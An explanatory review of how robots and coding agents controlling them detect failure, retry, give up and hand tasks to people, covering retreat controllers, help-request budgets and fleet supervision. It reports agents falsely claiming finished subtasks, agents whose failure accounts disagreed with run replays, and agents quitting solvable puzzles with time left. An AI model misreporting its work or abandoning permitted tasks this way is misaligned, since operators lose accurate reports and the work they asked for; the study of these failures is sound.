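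The judge's errors are most damaging on impossible tasks. It has a 23% chance of accepting each failed attempt as a success, so over four attempts the robot is more likely to report success than to give up. Allowing more attempts makes a false report even more likely.

A judge biased towards success, which recognises 90% of successes but only 64% of failures, has the same balanced accuracy as one that recognises 77% of each. It causes fewer needless retries but accepts a failed attempt as a success on 83% of impossible tasks.

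The judge's errors are probably not independent in practice, because a failed insertion may look the same every time. If a judge that is right 77% of the time always repeated its first verdict on a given outcome, the robot would report success on only 23% of impossible tasks. But the judge would also reject some successes every time, and the robot would repeat finished work until it reached the limit.

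### Agents that think they have finished

A coding agent often judges for itself whether it has completed a task. In RoboARCade, Sharma and colleagues counted an incorrect claim whenever an agent ended the episode or moved on before a subtask was complete. The rate ranged from 24% of attempted subtasks for GPT-6 Astra to 39% for Claude Opus 5, both using the 3D interface. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 described a nut as "lying flat around the peg base" although the nut had never been placed there.

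The 3D interface gave a better view than plain camera and depth images and slightly lowered the rate of false success claims, by 4 points for Astra and 5 for Fable. Showing Astra a successful example raised its overall score, but it still falsely claimed success in 12 of 50 trials, the same number as without the example.

*RoboQuest* (2026) reports similar results on a benchmark in which agents search for, inspect and test objects. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always ended by submitting their work as finished, but only 27% of Astra's submissions and 16% of Sol's were correct. Gemini 4 Argon submitted less often and was right 44% of the time.

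Wang and colleagues estimate that, of the failed RoboARC runs that agents chose to end, fewer than 1% ended with a false claim to have solved the puzzle. Only 7% of all failed runs got past the halfway point, so the agents usually had little reason to think they had finished. Robots probably make this mistake most often when they have nearly succeeded.

A robot that wrongly reports success stops retrying, but it doesn't count a failure or ask for help. It may then start a next step that depends on a part that is not in place.

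### Stopping too late and stopping too early

Wang and colleagues also recorded how each agent's failed runs ended. The shares for giving up are estimates from a sample of transcripts.

| Agent | Failed runs that used up the budget | Failed runs in which the agent gave up | Puzzles solved in the Standard condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 0% | 35% |
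| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 0% | 43% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 58% | 32% | 7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14% | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2% | 86% | 29% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 1% | 64% | 6% |

Every puzzle has a solution, so an agent that gave up because it thought the task impossible was mistaken, though it may have judged its own chances of success correctly. Most of the agents that gave up said that time was running out. In a lock-picking puzzle, Opus stopped for this reason with about 28 minutes left. In about 31% of the cases where Opus gave up, it had more than an hour left.

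The late successes of the more persistent agents suggest how many puzzles Opus may have missed by giving up sooner. In the Standard condition, Astra, Sol and Argon each solved about 7% of their remaining puzzles in the last 30 of the 190 minutes. At that rate, a real robot that used the full half hour on each puzzle would need about seven hours for each extra success. With full information and resets, the agents solved 16% to 26% of their remaining puzzles in the last half hour, or one for every two to three hours of robot time.

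Stopping early did not clearly lower Opus's success rate. It solved nearly as many puzzles as Argon in the Standard condition and more in the Privileged one, 81% against 73%. Persistence wastes only time and computing on a simulated robot, but stopping early might be better when a real arm is pressing on a jammed part. Opus also stopped early in *RoboQuest*, but with a median of only 24 of its 200 decisions left.

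A low step limit can also end runs that would have succeeded. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on simulated tasks, such as filling a cup from a tap, with a fixed step limit. It then let the runs that had timed out continue to ten times that limit, with an option to give up. Success rose from 25.6% to 61.5%, so nearly half of the earlier failures succeeded with more time. The gain is too large to dismiss, although the test had only three episodes per task.

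Extra time helps a policy much less if it cannot change its approach. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long household tasks, Landeg and Tambe found that doubling the step limit raised the success of three VLAs by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. A time limit that stops a coding agent too early may therefore be longer than a VLA needs.

### Backing up before trying again

An alarm can trigger a recovery instead of ending the task. When the detector in Landeg and Tambe's system, Backtrack, raises an alarm, the arm retraces its recent path and then the same VLA takes control again. The VLA needs no further training, and the detector adds less than 1% to the VLA's size.

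To retreat, the controller reverses the arm's recorded movements rather than the policy's commands. If a wall had blocked a commanded movement, reversing the command would try to undo a movement that never happened. The controller also runs the gripper's commands in reverse, so the gripper reopens if the arm retreats past the point where it grasped something. After each retreat, the alarm stays off for a set number of steps. The robot may retreat at most three times per episode.

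| VLA on LIBERO-Long | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Both columns use the same step limit, and the retreats count towards it. On a second simulated benchmark, all 12 settings tried with SmolVLA improved on the VLA alone, by 2.4 to 5.2 points.

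Retreating can help because the next attempt differs from the last. The arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, the scene may have changed, and the policy may choose different actions. SmolVLA's detector raised an alarm in 42.6% of its LIBERO-Long episodes, but the published figures imply that about 72% of those episodes failed despite the retreat. Varying the limit from one to five retreats made no clear difference for π0.5, which suggests that repeated retreats add little.

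When a policy seldom fails, false alarms can do more harm than the rescues do good. If the system rescues a fraction *c* of the failures but spoils a fraction *b* of the successes, the success rate changes by *cF* − *bS*, where *F* and *S* are the original shares of failures and successes. On the LIBERO tasks that vary the object, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lower the success rate even if the system rescued every failure. Backtrack slightly lowered the success rate in three of the nine combinations of a VLA and a group of shorter tasks.

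Poorly chosen settings can also lower the success rate on long tasks. With an alarm threshold of 0.90 and retreats of up to 150 steps, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 94.7% to 92.8%, but it rose to 95.6% with the same threshold and retreats fixed at 50 steps. Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats after frequent alarms may use up too much of the step limit.

Backtrack moves the arm back but does not restore the scene. A displaced object may stay where it is, and the returning arm may push it further. The method also cannot rescue a task that has become impossible. All the tests were in simulation, where an unnecessary retreat did no damage.

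### Choosing an action that leaves a way to finish

An alarm can also prompt the robot to reconsider its next action. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) addresses actions that look harmless but lead to a dead end. Its method, feasible-future decoding, would ideally weigh how likely the policy is to choose each action against the chance that the policy can still finish the task safely afterwards.

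Suppose a policy gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, and that it would finish safely 5% of the time after the first and 50% of the time after the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.03 and 0.10, so the second action is better. An action scores zero if this policy has no chance of finishing safely after it, however likely the policy is to choose it. Another controller might still be able to finish.

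A robot cannot calculate these chances exactly while it is moving, so the practical version estimates them. A quick check, called the gate, first tests whether the policy's chosen action needs further checking. If it does, the system compares a few alternatives and may replace the action.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in six settings of Safety-CHORES, a simulated benchmark that adds up penalties for unsafe events. The average penalty fell by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. In one run, a robot looking for an apple kept trying and failing to move forward. With the original policy, it never reached the apple and had a penalty of 23. With the new method, it broke out of the loop and reached the apple with a penalty of 11. A different safety method had a penalty of only 3 but stopped early without finding the apple.

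The method has two weaknesses as a guard against retry loops. If the gate accepts an action that leads to a dead end, the system never evaluates the alternatives. If no alternative passes the system's checks, the robot carries out the policy's original action. It should arguably stop at that point, so a designer could treat the lack of a passing alternative as a signal to give up.

### Written rules for giving up

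A coding agent can also follow a give-up rule in its instructions. The rule in *Learning from Physical Experience* allows an agent to give up only if it has direct evidence that the task is impossible or has no safe strategy left. Until then, it must make materially different attempts, for example by changing the viewpoint, grasp point, direction of approach or arm. A separate instruction forbids repeating an unchanged action after the same rejection.

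The agent, GPT-6 Astra, controlled a real two-armed robot on 12 tasks, with three trials per task and at most 100 decisions per trial. It succeeded in 2 of 36 trials when it saw only the current scene, and in 19 when it could also see its earlier actions and their results. Adding planning and stored lessons raised this to 23. The study did not compare versions with and without the give-up rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule works. The results suggest that a rule about different attempts needs a record of those attempts.

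Even with a record, the agent may run out of strategies too soon. After seeing a video of a towel being folded without mistakes, Astra grasped the near corners, retried the fold and eventually gave up. After seeing a video that included a recovery from a mistake, it checked its grip and pulled the towel closer before folding. So whether the agent has any strategy left to try depends partly on what it has seen.

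The rule can also keep an agent going for too long. Astra failed every trial of towel folding and of sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, with or without the added help. An agent that can always think of another variation never has to give up on such a task, so the limit of 100 decisions is still necessary.

The "materially different" requirement is also hard to enforce, because the agent itself judges whether an attempt qualifies. Three of RoboARC's strongest agents, Astra, Sol and Opus, often acted before working out a path, and some attempts after a miss changed only a step size or a force. An outer program could apply a stricter test, such as rejecting any new grasp within 1 cm and 10 degrees of one that has failed twice.

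## When should a robot hand over to a person?

A robot that gives up leaves its task unfinished, and might also leave an object in its gripper or a part wedged in a socket. Handover means passing the task, or a decision about it, to a person. That person may only need to answer a question, or may have to steer the arm remotely or walk over and move something. Asking too early interrupts people unnecessarily, but if the robot waits too long, it may already have knocked the object onto the floor.

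### Before or after the point of no return

The first methods came from reinforcement learning, where a robot practises a task thousands of times and somebody has to reset the scene between attempts. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes two policies trained together, one to attempt the task and the other to reset the scene. The reset policy also learns to estimate how well it could restore the scene after an action. If the estimate for the next action is too low, the robot aborts the attempt before taking that action, and the reset policy takes over without a person's help.

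The robot requests a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed *N* times in a row. Repeated failure is an imperfect sign that the state is irreversible, because a better policy might still recover. In one simulated task, an arm pushed a puck and could knock it out of reach. The method eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets as ordinary training, which resets the scene after every episode. Raising *N* from one to four cut the number of manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. If the state is irreversible, the robot learns nothing from the extra reset attempts.

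Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest choosing *N* according to how bad a reset would be.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, replaced the count of failed resets with a direct estimate of whether the robot can still recover from its current state. In their system, PAINT, a trained classifier makes this estimate, and the robot calls a person when the estimate falls below 0.5. Training also penalises actions that lead to irreversible states, so the robot learns to avoid them.

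The person who resets the scene also labels the recent states for the classifier. Once a state is irreversible, every later state is too, so the person only has to find the first irreversible state. They check the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains that state, and so on. This takes about ten checks for 1,000 states.

In simulation, PAINT asked for help 80 times while learning to move a mug and 124 times while learning to insert a peg, roughly once every 25,000 steps. It still needed more than 1,000 labels for the mug and 2,000 for the peg. If the classifier mistakes an irreversible state for a recoverable one, the robot may continue for a long time without asking for help. In a maze, the classifier made the opposite mistake and marked everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. That did no harm in training,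 but a deployed robot with the same classifier would call people unnecessarily.

### Keeping requests within a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user decide how often the robot may ask for help. The robot asks when a state is novel or risky. A state is novel if several versions of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations, produce different actions. It is risky if the robot's estimated chance of completing the task, which is learned from data, is low. With a budget of 1%, the software sets the thresholds for novelty and risk at the levels that 1% of past states exceeded. The budget therefore holds only while new states resemble past ones, and a robot that meets unfamiliar objects may ask far more often.

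The robot takes control back only when its proposed actions again match the person's and the risk has fallen below its usual level. This condition is stricter than the one for asking for help, so that control does not switch rapidly back and forth.

In a simulated test, the robot had to thread a ring over a peg. A ring wedged against the peg, which might also start a retry loop, counted as risky. The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials alone and in all 20 trials with help, making about 1.4 requests per trial. SafeDAgger, an older method, made 4.0 requests per trial but succeeded in 17 of 20, so asking more often did not guarantee better results. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help.

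Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots. The participants played a card-matching game between requests for help. In another condition, they watched the robots continuously and decided for themselves when to step in.

| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Mean robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
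| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| Continuous watching | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game | not reported |

Watching the robots continuously took all the participants' attention, yet the robots completed fewer tasks than with ThriftyDAgger. The researchers suggest that people struggled to monitor three robots at once.

### Newer triggers

Some recent methods use a VLA's own output to decide when to hand over to a person. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty about each token, the small unit in which some VLAs produce their actions. *SAFE* found this kind of uncertainty to be a weak signal of failure, but *INSIGHT* trains a second model on how it changes over time. The second model triggered handovers most reliably when people had labelled its training data in detail.

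*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a system that also chooses which kind of help to request. If the instruction is unclear, the robot asks a question. It requests physical intervention only when none of the actions sampled from its policy would achieve the task. The system had the lowest intervention rate of the methods compared, although the comparison counted each question as one step of human effort.

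*Assistron* (2026) takes early handover furthest. A VLA moves the arm towards an object, then passes control to a person with a joystick at the moment of grasp or release. This requires the person to act every time, but the handover doesn't depend on the robot failing first.

### Asking early and asking late

Suppose an early check takes a person 20 seconds and prevents an accident that would take 120 seconds to repair. Asking early saves time on average if more than one warning in six is right. If switching tasks and back adds a minute to each interruption, a check takes 80 seconds and a repair takes 180, so more than 44% of warnings must be right. Landeg and Tambe's failure detector, whose alarms were right about 45% of the time at its lower threshold, would barely meet that requirement. If the accident would break something valuable, asking early is worthwhile even when most warnings are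 false.

This arithmetic assumes that the person's help works. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) do not assume this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a study of robots exploring tunnels, where a remote operator can set a new waypoint when a robot gets stuck. Their method learns from past missions how much progress the robot would make with and without an intervention. In training, a request is rewarded if the operator's help leads to progress. A request that nobody answers is rewarded if the robot stays stuck and penalized if it gets moving by itself.

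The researchers compared this learned method with simpler rules, including one that raises an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. They report that the learned method explored more efficiently, raised fewer unnecessary alerts and helped novice operators without making experts less effective. The experiments covered only navigation, but the same idea could apply to manipulation, since a remote helper who cannot feel a jammed plug may do no better than the robot.

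### When one person helps many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide a few people among many robots. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends free people to the robots with the highest scores. Each person stays for a minimum time so that they don't switch robots too often. The paper's own version puts robots that have stopped and need a physical reset first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, the stopped robots wait instead, because people can improve a poor policy more by demonstrating than by resetting.

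The main experiment had 100 robots and ten supervisors, all simulated. The method achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of supervision as the alternatives. It did less well when robot hands had to turn a cube without dropping it, perhaps because prompt resets gave the hands more chances to drop it again. In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push cubes, and the method's advantage was small. This was partly because a policy may be uncertain when several actions are equally good, even though it doesn't need help then.

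The method assumes that people can switch between robots instantly and that every reset takes the same time. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, adds that the method ignores network delays and that getting timely help to a fleet of humanoids is still an unsolved problem.

To see why these delays matter, suppose each robot works for an average of 60 minutes before it needs help, and each request takes one person an average of three minutes. Requests arrive at random, their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and a robot stops until it gets help.

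| Robots | Share of the person's time spent helping | Average wait before help starts | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 2 minutes | 9.2 |
| 20 | 84% | 8 minutes | 16.8 |
| 30 | 99% | 28 minutes | 19.8 |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 57 minutes | 20.0 |

When two requests overlap, one robot has to wait, and this can happen even if the person is free more than half the time. The person can answer at most 20 requests an hour, and each answer lets a robot work for an hour on average. So on average no more than 20 robots can be working at once, however many the operator buys.

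Small changes have large effects near that limit. With 20 robots, if the person needs an extra minute per request to switch and understand the scene, the average wait rises from 8 to 20 minutes. If the robots instead ask for help twice as often and each request still takes three minutes, the wait rises to 27 minutes. Adding a second person cuts this wait to about three minutes. Real waits may be longer than the model predicts, because robots that share a policy may all fail at once when the lighting or packaging changes.

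*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced switching by giving two people different jobs. One watched 12 real robots, triggered takeovers and reset objects, while the other, at a remote control station, steered whichever robot needed help. After retraining on the resulting data, the robots succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on four tasks. These results measure how much the policies improved and don't show how long the robots waited.

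### What a robot does while it waits

PAINT can make a robot take random actions after it requests help, to gather more examples of irreversible states. This improved learning in the simulated maze, but a real robot that moved at random beside a fallen glass could make things worse. A deployed robot should usually keep still, or put down what it is holding if there is a clear place for it.

Keeping still can also do harm. In the Open Ant test, small motors that kept pushing against a load shut down after about 30 minutes, roughly the average wait in the example with 30 robots. A robot that may wait that long therefore needs to stop pushing before it joins the queue. It also needs a plan for when nobody answers, such as lowering its arm onto a rest.

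In Wang and colleagues' model, a software agent that asks for a missing detail can keep searching while it waits, and it no longer needs an answer if it finds the detail itself. A robot could similarly start another task while it waits, as long as it doesn't disturb the scene where it got stuck.

When all the robots' questions take equally long to answer and only the person can answer them, the person should start with the one where delay would do the most harm. For example, a robot that is losing its grip on a glass should come before one that sits idle beside an empty tray. This rule may conflict with the Fleet-DAgger order, which puts robots that have already stopped ahead of those that are only at risk.

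### A safe handover, step by step

When a robot hands over to a person, it has to stop its current movement and delete the ones it has already planned. The robots used by Zhai and colleagues discard outdated actions when a takeover signal arrives. In *I3L* (2026), a study of learning from human corrections, a Franka arm discards its pending plans both when a person takes over and when the person lets go. These systems show that discarding planned movements is practical, but not how much damage it prevents.

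*Self-Sensing Compliant Anthropomorphic Hand for Speed-Dictated Shared Force Control in Teleoperation* (2026) tested the benefit more directly in a small experiment, although in this case control passed from the person to the robot. An operator closed a robot hand around a cup using three types of grasp. In one of them, the hand detected contact within 0.17 seconds and ignored the operator's further closing commands. All three grasps squashed the cup when the hand kept following the operator, but left it intact when the hand took over.

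The robot should release the force stored in a blocked arm without dropping the object it holds. The controller can do this by moving the arm's target pose back to its measured pose. Doing the same to the gripper could remove the squeeze that holds the object, so the gripper should keep its grip or loosen it gradually while the robot checks for slipping.

*EgoWild2Dex* (2026) describes a system that starts the person's control from the robot's last command, so that the robot doesn't move suddenly. This preserves a hand's grip, but if an arm's last command was 50 mm inside a wall, the arm would keep pressing after the person took over. The robot should therefore relax the arm first and then start the takeover from the new target. This order is sensible practice but not an experimental result.

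Before handing over to a person, the arm should retreat if the path is clear, and the gripper should stay closed on anything that might fall. Landeg and Tambe's controller may reopen the gripper during a retreat, but they tested retreats only as preparation for another attempt. If a part is wedged, pulling back may damage it, so the arm may have to stay where it is.

A robot that hands over to a person should preserve the scene so that the person can see the original problem. It should make no further attempts, keep its arm out of the camera's view where possible, and save the images from before the failure. This practice is sensible but has not been tested directly.

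**The robot should report what happened.** A useful request for help would list the task, the number of attempts, what changed between them, the highest force and the reason for stopping. It should also warn the person if the gripper is holding something. The software should take these facts from its logs, because in RoboARC the coding agents' accounts of their failures often disagreed with replays of the runs. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* supports separating questions from requests for physical help, but what the rest of the report should contain is untested.

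The transfer can be gradual. On one of the robots in *I3L*, commands shift from the policy to the person over two seconds. The control interface also affects how well the person can help. Operators controlling a robot's hands and arms with the method in *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) had 87.5% fewer grasp failures on one task than with ordinary remote control, and finished 19% sooner. They began the test already in control, so these figures don't cover the moment of takeover.

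When the person lets go, the robot needs a new plan based on the corrected scene. The robots in *I3L* hold still until that plan arrives.

### What deployed robots show

Remote help is already part of commercial robotics. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues named Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as companies whose robots or vehicles call on remote human helpers. Their list does not show how often this happens.

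In a trial by the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, six of its G2 humanoids began a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store at 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, cites the company's own count of 1,730 completed tasks, including 683 customer receptions, 369 items fetched or delivered and 277 restocking inspections. About 39% of the tasks were therefore receptions, which may have involved no handling of objects.

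TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that four of the robots finished the shift and the other two did not perform well enough to continue. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, repeats an industry newsletter's account of what went wrong. One robot could not get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop, and the other could not stock shelves. Neely does not explain whether the first robot left by itself or on a person's command, or how many times either robot tried before it stopped.

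The task total also does not show how much people helped, because a task completed with a remote operator's help could still count towards it. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, asks how much of the work was truly autonomous.

AGIBOT's factory figures are more impressive but also come from the company. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at a tablet factory, with each operation taking 18 to 20 seconds. One robot would need 11 to 13 hours to do that many tasks, so several robots probably shared the work or some operations overlapped. The Pudong New Area government's *From stage to factory floor* (2026) adds that the robots worked "without human intervention", but the page is promotional and Pudong is AGIBOT's home district.

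In June, AGIBOT (2026) claimed a 99.99% success rate, or about six failures, over 64,828 tasks during a six-day livestream from the same company's factory. A robot on an assembly line repeats nearly the same task thousands of times, so this rate would not predict how often a robot in a shop or a home needs help.

To calculate how many robots one person can support, an operator needs to know how often the robots request help and how many minutes each request takes. AGIBOT's task totals provide neither. Much smaller laboratory records can be more informative. On the SO-101, Telrandhe and Sharma logged every intervention, the time it took, and the failed attempts around it. Neely recommends asking robot vendors for a similar log, covering "how often it stops, what it does when it stops, and who notices".
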